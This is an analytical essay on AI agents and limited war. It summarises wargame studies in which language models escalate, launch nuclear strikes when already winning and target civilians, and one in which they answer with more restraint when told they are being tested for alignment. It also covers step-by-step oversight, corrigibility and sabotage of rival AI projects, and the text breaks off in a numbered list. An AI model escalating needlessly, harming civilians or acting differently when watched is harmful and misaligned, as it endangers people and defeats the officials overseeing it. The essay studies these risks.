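Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) reject machine command altogether in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command depends on abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to a plausible explanation. For example, a commander who sees enemy trucks moving at night has to guess whether they mean an attack, a retreat or a trick. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalizes from many past examples. In their view, neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and faster computers will not make machines able to command.

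*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old joke about Vietnam that shows what can go wrong with generalizing from data. In the joke, officials feed all their figures on the war into a computer on a Friday and ask when they will win, and on Monday they find the answer that they won in 1965.

Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College thinks AI can support abduction. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) imagines a model that detects armored vehicles spread out in an unusual way. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting air defenses. The model then searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and updates its assessment as new reports arrive. In Pfaff's account, machines can also generate explanations, while people interpret them, judge the risks and decide what to do.

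Hunter and Bowen's argument is weaker than it was. It concerns narrow machine learning, and they dismiss general AI as science fiction in a note. Agents that complete week-long technical tasks have to form and test explanations of some kind, even if there is no agreed name for the process. War Room (2025), an Army War College publication, goes much further and recommends that military research assume human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI, even in war. This seems reasonable as an assumption about prediction. People have a poor record of forecasting wars, as Renic concedes. In 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly.

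But better abduction would not give an agent the political values in the example. An agent might work out China's intentions better than anyone in Washington and still not know how much risk the United States should accept to unify Korea, because that depends on what Americans and Koreans were willing to lose and on who had the right to decide for them.

Testing the predictions would also be difficult. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to check across many judgments whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Officials could test an agent this way on supply delays or enemy patrols. Great-power intervention, where a mistake matters most, is so rare that the same test would hardly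 be possible. Pfaff similarly points out that a failed plan may have been the best available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI systems should shape operational and strategic decisions so that the United States can keep its competitive edge. It accepts that people will often find the systems' most decisive recommendations impossible to understand. That would make political control very difficult, since a minister who can't follow a plan can't tell whether it wins quickly because it is clever or because it gives up a limit that kept a third power out of the war.

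If every level of command used the same model, an error in its objective would also be harder to catch. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* asks whether heavy reliance on AI would centralize command inside "an imperfect model". General Stratemeyer and MacArthur's headquarters disagreed about the importance of the order to bomb the Yalu bridges, but two copies of the same model would probably have agreed.

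### Learning the political purpose or asking for it

A more promising reply to these critics is that officials need not specify the political object completely, because an agent could learn it from their behavior or ask them about it.

Carey's work on demonstrations shows that a teacher may leave something out of the written objective only if the demonstrations convey it. An agent could therefore study past decisions and infer limits that nobody wrote down. But a decision reflects both what officials want and what they believe. Suppose an agent knows the example's other numbers and sees a government choose the far frontier over the border. The government might put the chance of intervention at 0.50 and value the frontier at more than 235, or it might put the chance below 0.15 and value the frontier at 130. Either would explain the choice, and an agent that drew the wrong conclusion would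 take far too much risk in the next war.

Truman's orders during the Korean War would have confused an agent trying to learn his values from them. It might have learned from his orders of October 1950 that unification was worth a great deal, and then from those of the following spring that it was not worth fighting for. His values probably changed much less than his estimate of what China would do.

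Asking is simpler, and an agent that is unsure what its government wants has a reason to ask. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent thinks the government may value the far frontier at either 130 or 250, with equal probability. Advancing then has an expected political value of either −20 or 100, an average of 40, so without asking, the agent would hold the border, which is worth 85. If it asks first, it can hold the border when the answer is 130 and advance when the answer is 250. The average of 85 and 100 is 92.5, so asking adds 7.5 points. The agent will ask if the delay reduces the expected value by less than that.

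If the agent had been certain that the figure was 130, it would have gained nothing by asking. Designers who want an agent to consult ministers should therefore leave it uncertain about what the ministers want. Uncertainty also helps with corrigibility, because an agent that is unsure of its objective can treat an order to halt as evidence of what the government wants, and so need not see obeying as a loss.

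In fast fighting, the harm from waiting for an answer may outweigh the benefit of having it, and the agent would then act on its best guess. Asking officials frequently can also fail if they stop thinking about the questions. Renic cites a report that Israeli personnel using the Lavender targeting system normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. He recommends keeping some slack in decisions about force so that people can weigh political and moral considerations. An agent designed for speed would have to wait while they do so.

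Another approach is to let the agent plan only a short way ahead and have overseers approve each step with the longer term in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which training language-model agents this way prevented them from cheating through multi-step plans. Johnson's Tuesday lunches were a similar form of approval, and they did not keep him out of a bombing campaign that lasted more than three years. Overseers would need to review the whole course of a campaign as well as its next step.

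Asking also fails if the government has no answer, as Ambassador Taylor found in Saigon in March 1965. An agent in his position would need a default for when no answer came. If it took silence as permission to continue, it would go on escalating while ministers avoided the question. Holding its position instead would leave the decision to expand the war with the ministers, although the troops might have to wait somewhere exposed.

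## What AI models do in simulated wars and bounded missions

Researchers study how AI models handle force by giving them roles in simulated crises. They use large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on vast amounts of text, and mostly test them as sold, without a stopping rule or other limits a government might add. The results give a rough idea of how such a model would plan a war for a defense ministry that took no special precautions.

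*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight nations for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, none became more peaceful over a simulation, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, escalated most. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now several generations old.

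### Nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. In each of the 329 turns, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

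The models chose from 30 actions. The program scored each action on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A return to the starting positions scored 0, and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without the scores.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. The rules explain much of this. Territory went to whichever side took the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would therefore lose territory unless the opponent conceded even more, and the rules did not allow a negotiated peace in exchange. A human player who wanted to win would probably have avoided concessions too.

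GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. In the median open-ended game, its most extreme action scored 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median was 900, halfway between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline.

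To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. It had chosen the final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Scoring those games by the level the model chose lowers its median with a deadline to roughly 790, still far above 175. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in a scenario where it was told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

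Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines included a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. The briefing for one of the games with deadlines included the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding to the deadline, the scenario or both.

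The scenario with the smallest political aim is perhaps the most troubling. Two states competed for rare earth deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get all the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It won. Under Clausewitz's rule, the decision would have depended on whether the mines were worth a nuclear strike. The game's only penalty for the strike was damage to both sides' forces, and it ended before the other side could retaliate.

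Payne also looked for signs that the models would stop advancing at the right time. Claude occasionally consolidated its gains, but the models more often pressed on. They did treat all-out attacks on cities as a separate category. Claude threatened such an attack in about two-thirds of its games and never carried one out. But this limit is much higher on the escalation scale than the one Schelling thought most important, between using nuclear weapons and not using them at all. The game's rules may have encouraged the models to cross Schelling's line, because a threat against cities brought its full territorial gain only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

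With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the results considerably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models tested.

### One decision at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for single decisions instead of having them play out a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

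The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

Some versions added a sentence stating that the situation endangered the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together they increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may have come from either the danger to the state or the suggestion of a strike, so the experiment is weak evidence about how existential stakes affect a model's recommendations.

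The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the added sentences did. On average, the models made nuclear recommendations 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect real doctrine. For example, in a sample of answers given on China's behalf, a quarter mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

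The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Part of this variation came from the researchers' settings, which left the models' answers fairly random. Even so, two officials who asked the same question could get very different recommendations.

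GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in every game with a deadline, yet it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its one-off decisions in the benchmark. Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, because a single strike in a fifteen-turn game was enough for the whole game to count, and the threshold also included threats against cities. But the games also rewarded escalation with territory, while the benchmark had no score for the models to pursue.

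A fixed list of answers can exclude responses that models would prefer. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample and let the models reject every option, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Their own proposals often combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Limited wars depend on this kind of bargaining, which the main experiment did not allow. Several of the eight models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also been superseded.

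### A known last round

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simpler experiment to separate the effect of an ending from the effect of a story. In each round, two agents chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if both did nothing, third best if both attacked, and worst if it did nothing while the other attacked. Four models played 320 games in all. OpenAI has since replaced two of them, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

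No game could last longer than ten rounds. The share of games that ended in war was 65% when the agents did not know about this limit and 100% when they did. Anthropic's Sonnet started no wars in its 20 games without a known limit, but all 20 of its games with a known limit ended in war.

Most of these wars did not wait for the final round. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 ended in war in round one. The models' written reasoning often gave the standard argument from game theory, called backward induction:

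1. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other agent does.
2. Both agents can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to hold back then either.
3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, until attacking in round one looks best.

Only the agents' knowledge of the ending changed, so this is better evidence than Payne's games that an ending can itself cause aggression. A known last round also meets Clausewitz's condition that the result be final. But the game closely resembles a textbook exercise, and the models had probably learned the answer in training. The agents also cannot fight a limited war, because they can only keep the peace or end the game.

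The result is still a reason for caution about stopping rules based on a date. A government that wants a short campaign might tell an agent to end its operations on the thirtieth day. An agent that reasoned as these models did could treat that day as its last chance to gain anything, and the enemy's agent could expect it to.

Adding a third agent to the game raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81%. Letting two agents message each other lowered it to 42.5%. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. The messages were not binding, however, and in 27 of the 34 wars that still occurred, one agent attacked while the other did nothing.

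### Whether a model stops once it has won

A bounded agent has to recognize when it has gained enough. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes close to testing this. Nine models each advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy Beta and win the game without possible retaliation. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics.

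The models made one decision, in the tenth and last round. In one scenario, Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In another, the sides were level. In the third, Alpha controlled 55% of the resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha would win whether it launched or not. The table shows how often each model launched in 30 runs with English instructions.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha has already won |
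|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Four models launched every time, even though Alpha had already won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained one launch by writing that the strike "eliminates all residual risk", which is how an agent that maximizes its chance of success would reason. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a bounded agent because it launched only when it could not otherwise win, but it still destroyed a defenseless country in 90% of those runs.

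The experiment makes launching unusually attractive because it carries no penalty or risk and the instructions describe the scenario as an academic simulation. Touchent chose that framing partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore show that these models would take an unnecessary and terrible action in a game that rewarded it, but not how often they would recommend one to a real government. Most of the nine models also have newer versions.

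### What instructions can change

Simple instructions can make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little training against harmful answers. Before each move, they told it to write its private thoughts about ways to de-escalate. This cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and ended nuclear attacks. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

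Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero also lowered the score, by 48%. This required no instruction about war at all.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that a user can make one small model less escalatory in one game. The nations still escalated over the fourteen days, though less. An agent in a limited war also has to obtain something and then stop, but Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that gave up everything it wanted could therefore have scored very well.

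Instructions can also make a model more likely to launch. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, it launched in 93% of runs in which Alpha had already won, up from 40% without that instruction. When told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37%. Neither instruction mentioned restraint or aggression. A ministry that relied on careful wording would have to check that other, apparently harmless wording did not undo its effect.

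Models also respond differently when told that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied 20 models acting as a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The war's political aim was limited to making another government change a policy. The prompts described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, in every combination. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

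That sentence reduced the average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

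Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence practically reveals which answer the tester hopes for, and a model trained to be helpful may supply it. Either way, a government that openly tests a model for restraint may see more restraint than its officers will get when they use it. Calling the task a game may make models less restrained, as it did when models that had refused to discuss a nuclear strike agreed to play Touchent's game.

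This experiment used much newer models than the other experiments did, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so sensitivity to wording is not limited to older models. But it never varied the importance of the policy that the war was meant to change, so it can't show whether a model would accept greater sacrifices to change a more important policy, as Clausewitz thought a government should.

### Missions with limits

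Limits on means have also failed in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all of which newer models have replaced. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilian from military targets, but all three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 made an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average score of their strikes on the study's index of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A short test could therefore miss a limit that weakens during a long campaign.

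None of the simulated-war experiments gives a model both an order to win and a limited aim. Touchent orders models to win but sets no limited aim. Chupilkin sets a limited aim but asks models only whether to start the war.

Researchers could combine simulated wars and bounded missions in a test modeled on the Korean War. They could tell a model to restore a border and to win, let it drive the invader out, and then offer it an easy advance across the border while a neighboring power issues warnings. They would need to score both whether the model held the border and whether it stopped there. Otherwise a model that refused to fight would look as restrained as one that fought, succeeded and stopped.

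## How existential stakes weaken or strengthen limits

A government that has driven an invader back to the border may want its AI agent to keep advancing if the government believes the enemy will one day return and destroy the country. Holding the border was best in the example of the three courses of action, which left out any threat to the state's survival. Adding that threat can make the far advance the best course. But if the advance could itself lead to the country's destruction, it becomes the worst course again.

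### The three courses when survival is at risk

Suppose that an enemy left intact behind the old border has a 0.30 chance of eventually destroying the nation. Taking the buffer zone reduces that chance to 0.20, and advancing to the far frontier reduces it to 0.05. Let L be the loss from national destruction, measured in the same points as before. The expected political values become:

- 85 − 0.30L for holding the old border
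- 60 − 0.20L for taking the buffer zone
- −20 − 0.05L for advancing to the far frontier

Holding is best when L is below 250, and the buffer zone is best when L is between 250 and about 533. Above that, advancing to the far frontier is best for the government, despite the 0.50 chance that the third power will enter the war.

So far we have assumed that a wider war costs 300 points. If the third power has nuclear weapons, it too might destroy the country. The table sets L at 1,000 and shows what happens when the cost of a wider war also rises to 1,000.

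| Course | Chance that the enemy later destroys the nation | Expected value if a wider war costs 300 | Expected value if a wider war costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the old border | 0.30 | −215 | −250 |
| Take a buffer zone | 0.20 | −140 | −245 |
| Advance to the far frontier | 0.05 | −70 | −420 |

The far advance goes from the best course to the worst. It would stay the worst however large the losses grew, as long as the two disasters were equally bad, because its chances of disaster add up to 0.55, compared with 0.35 for each of the other courses. The buffer zone's advantage over holding is too small to rely on, because holding would be better if the zone reduced the chance of destruction to 0.21 instead of 0.20.

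Ministers could set and change the aim in all these cases, so force can remain under political control even when the limits on it disappear. Mutual danger can then restore those limits. An agent that maximizes military advantage advances in every case. When the loss from a wider war is 300 and L is 1,000, the government happens to want this, but the agent would still advance if the third power acquired nuclear weapons the next day.

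### Growing aims in the First World War

Between 1914 and 1918 the fear of leaving an enemy intact greatly enlarged both sides' aims. Germany's leaders told their public they were fighting in self-defense. On September 9, 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg approved a memorandum that sought lasting security by ending France's position as a great power, pushing Russia back from the German border and turning Belgium into a vassal state. Historians dispute how far the memorandum was settled policy. On the Allied side, Britain and France promised Constantinople to Russia and Austrian territory to Italy in the spring of 1915.

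Mounting losses often made both sides less willing to make peace, although Clausewitz's rule implies the opposite. A return to the old borders would have given governments nothing to show for hundreds of thousands of deaths and left the enemy able to try again. The sacrifices seemed to raise the value of the object rather than exceed it.

In January 1917 German naval leaders accepted a large risk of a wider war because they predicted that unrestricted submarine attacks would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American help could matter. Bethmann Hollweg had resisted the plan because he expected it to bring the United States into the war, but he gave way. The United States declared war in April. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, judges that American entry contributed significantly to Germany's defeat.

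Hindenburg and Ludendorff ran Germany's war effort, while David Lloyd George in Britain and Georges Clemenceau in France kept civilians in charge. All of them refused a compromise peace, so a failure of political control does not fully explain the escalation.

War aims also grew in the Second World War, with better reason. Poland, France and Britain did not go to war in 1939 to transform the German state, as the political philosopher Michael Walzer points out in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the book itself, he argues that the Nazis' genocide as well as their aggression justified the later demand for unconditional surrender. He thinks a negotiated peace might have been morally imaginable with the Kaiser, but not with Hitler. A government may therefore be right to enlarge its aim when it learns what kind of enemy it faces, but its AI agent should not make that decision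 for it.

### Submarines, bombs and gas

The high stakes of the Second World War did not destroy every limit on how Britain and Germany fought. Both began the war pledging restraint in submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of poison gas. They soon abandoned the first two limits but kept the third. Legro argues that a difference in stakes can't explain the different outcomes because all three cases come from the same war.

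International rules required a submarine to provide for the safety of passengers and crew before sinking a merchant or passenger ship. Hitler, who hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States, ordered his submarines to obey them. On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, and 112 people died. Its captain, Lemp, claimed that he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship, although the evening was clear. Legro blames the captain's training. Karl Dönitz, the submarine commander, had taught his crews to attack trade aggressively and never miss an opportunity. The crews got instructions on how to follow the rules only on the eve of war.

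British submariners had trained mainly to gather intelligence and attack warships. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range, surfaced, and ordered it to stop for a search. A German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon*'s captain could lawfully have sunk it.

The roles were reversed in the air. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Germany did not retaliate in kind, because its air force mostly expected to support the army. On August 24, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Winston Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Churchill may have known that the German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force had spent two decades preparing to win wars by bombing an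 enemy's industry and morale, so it was also most prepared for this kind of attack.

Neither army liked gas, because it slowed movement and complicated operations. When Polish troops used mustard gas against Germans in 1939, German commanders chose to believe that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian harbor of Bari. The gas helped kill soldiers and about 1,000 civilians, and the Allies tried to cover up the cause. Even in 1945, as their state collapsed, German leaders gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport so that the Allies would have no pretext to use gas. Mercy does not explain this restraint in battle, since the same regime had murdered millions of Jews, many of them in gas chambers.

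Legro attributes the pattern to organizational culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Services excused accidents that involved a weapon they disliked and seized on accidents that justified a method they favored. His evidence is strongest for such accidents, the subject of his article, and weaker for deliberate decisions to abandon a limit. Fear still plays an important part in his account.

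In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas, and British officers ignored the reports partly because they feared gas attacks on India. But both sides could also retaliate for attacks on cities, and London and Berlin were still bombed. Fear of retaliation probably preserved the limit on gas because neither side's commanders much wanted to use gas. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) finds that, across wars, states have generally kept treaties on chemical weapons and broken limits on targeting civilians.

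Lemp's attack illustrates the risk of adding restrictions late. An AI agent trained to seek every advantage might treat an ambiguous contact as a target, even after officials tell it to be careful. Developers would need to build the limits into its training and test it on cases where the lawful choice means losing an opportunity.

### Desperation short of national destruction

States also abandon limits when their survival is not at stake. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes finds two main reasons states deliberately attack civilians. Some want to conquer and annex the territory where the civilians live. Others are stuck in long wars of attrition and become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. His cases include the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which caused severe hunger. Britain was facing a long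 war with heavy losses, but not its own destruction.

Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies in wars of attrition kill about as many noncombatants as autocracies do, and perhaps more. He sees this as qualified support for theories that democratic accountability may make leaders more willing to kill foreign civilians, because they must answer to voters for dead soldiers.

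Losses in a war can wear down limits even when the political object stays small, so a state that cares about limits has a reason to want forces capable of winning quickly. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies were able to win in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without deliberately attacking civilians because they quickly defeated much weaker enemies. He doubts that the same restraint would survive a war against a stronger opponent. A fast and accurate AI agent might also help preserve limits by shortening a war, but an agent that kept fighting past the political object would lengthen the war and bring back the desperation that weakens them.

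### The argument from supreme emergency

Walzer believes that armies must not target noncombatants, with one narrow exception that he calls a supreme emergency. Bellamy (2004) explains its two conditions in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*. The danger must be imminent, so that leaders have no other way to fight and win. It must also be of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as massacre on a large scale, and not just ordinary defeat. Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions when it bombed German cities between 1940 and 1942, but not after the United States and the Soviet Union had entered the war and Germany had begun to lose battles.

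Bellamy rejects the exception for four reasons:

- It contradicts Walzer's own view that noncombatants have rights which useful results can't override.
- It weakens one of the most important restraints on war.
- It rests on invented history, since Britain had the help of the Commonwealth in 1940 and had other courses open to it, as Walzer partly admits.
- It is bad strategy, because armies should direct their force against the enemy's military in pursuit of political goals.

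Attacking civilians often wastes force, but Bellamy can't know in advance that it will never be the only effective course, so his strategic objection is too sweeping. His alternative is more persuasive. In an emergency, he would let leaders accept a greater risk to civilians near military targets, as long as they never target civilians. This gives a threatened state more freedom without removing the limit. The philosopher Brian Orend thinks an absolute ban on targeting civilians is unrealistic in such an emergency, and that leaders would do wrong whatever they chose.

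Other writers dispute how narrow the exception can be. Lund (2011) defends it in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* as narrow and consistent with Walzer's respect for political communities. Igor Primoratz calls it too vague and proposes a different version in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Jeremy Waldron considers whether an enemy could invoke it too in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. This is a serious problem in practice because both sides in a war may sincerely believe they face destruction, and Bellamy notes that every nation at war thinks its danger is supreme.

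The bombing of Germany continued long after the period in which Walzer defends it, and most of the bombs fell after 1942. By then Britain had built the aircraft, trained the crews and promised results, which made the campaign hard to stop. A government that removes an AI agent's limits in an emergency could find it equally hard to restore them, so it would need to give the removal an expiry date from the start.

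Even if Walzer is right, his argument doesn't justify a maximizing agent. It justifies only what a state must do to escape disaster, and only until the danger recedes. An agent that sought every available advantage would ignore both restrictions.

### Nuclear restraint since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people still disagree about why. Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation, and it fits the example in which a wider war is as bad as defeat. But the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where the enemy had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using such weapons is unacceptable. Skeptics reply that American leaders feared Soviet and Chinese reactions and saw few useful targets. Whichever view is right, luck and Schelling's conspicuous line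 between use and non-use may also have helped.

There are few historical tests of whether nuclear states would keep limits on force when their survival was at stake. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in defeat, but neither faced destruction. Israel may have come closest to facing it in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked and some Israeli leaders feared for the state. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by then, but its conventional forces recovered within days. The long absence of nuclear war is therefore better evidence that nuclear states will accept limited defeats without using nuclear weapons than that they would accept destruction without using them.

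Governments also had to maintain the mutual danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit defenses against ballistic missiles. If one side had believed it could block retaliation, it might have been tempted to strike first, and the other might have struck before the defenses were ready. The two governments deliberately kept themselves vulnerable, whereas an agent that maximized military advantage would have built the defenses.

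### Whether AI could provide a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage would remove the mutual danger by giving one state a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might provide such a lead, according to AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They distinguish a decisive advantage from a smaller one that would let a state subdue other countries but leave nuclear deterrence in place.

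The larger advantage would come from automated research. Developers might build an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then run 10,000 copies of it. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The resulting systems could design weapons.

Such an advantage could meet all three of Clausewitz's conditions for a war without limits. A year of secret research might produce a weapon that rivals had never studied, so an attack could be sudden. AI systems that located every missile submarine and mobile launcher might let a state disarm a nuclear rival in a single blow. The result could also be final. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the winner might keep its lead indefinitely and use AI surveillance to build a regime that nobody could overthrow. A government that believed all this would have little reason to limit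 its use of force.

There are good arguments against each step. Such a project needs large data centers that are easy to see from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that spies could easily penetrate most AI companies. Rivals would therefore probably know about the project long before it produced a weapon. They might still misjudge its progress, because a software breakthrough may not be visible from outside.

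A disarming blow would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If a rival had 400 warheads left and a new defense stopped 95% of them, 20 would still arrive. The attacker could not rehearse against the real enemy, who could add warheads or decoys while the attacker built the defense. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the American missile-defense program of the 1980s failed to produce a reliable shield. They also expect that the speed of building any new defense would depend on a country's factories, even if superintelligence supplied the design.

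It is also doubtful that a decisive advantage would be final. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop Soviet control of Eastern Europe, the Berlin blockade or the communist victory in China. Its arsenal was small, so the precedent isn't exact. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. But that conquest took about two years and depended on tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

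These objections make a sudden and final victory unlikely but not impossible, and research at such speed would have no close precedent. Leaders would also act on what they believed, so a false belief that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead could start a war as easily as a true one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

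Fast military AI could weaken limits without giving either side a decisive lead. Compagnoni (2023) argues in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* that a state expecting a relentless attack must be ready to defend itself relentlessly, which could produce mindless escalation. Programmers could set policy limits beforehand, but policy would have less influence once fighting began.

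Compagnoni also imagines two perfectly rational AI commanders that calculate who would win and settle the matter without a battle. Clausewitz had called this idea "war by algebra" and thought that passion made it impossible. Existential stakes would be an obstacle even without passion, because a state that would be destroyed if it accepted the result would have strong reason to fight, even with little chance of winning.

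### Mutual sabotage as a new limit

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to restore a kind of mutual danger by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival seeking a decisive lead could respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly corrupts the training of the rival's AI models.
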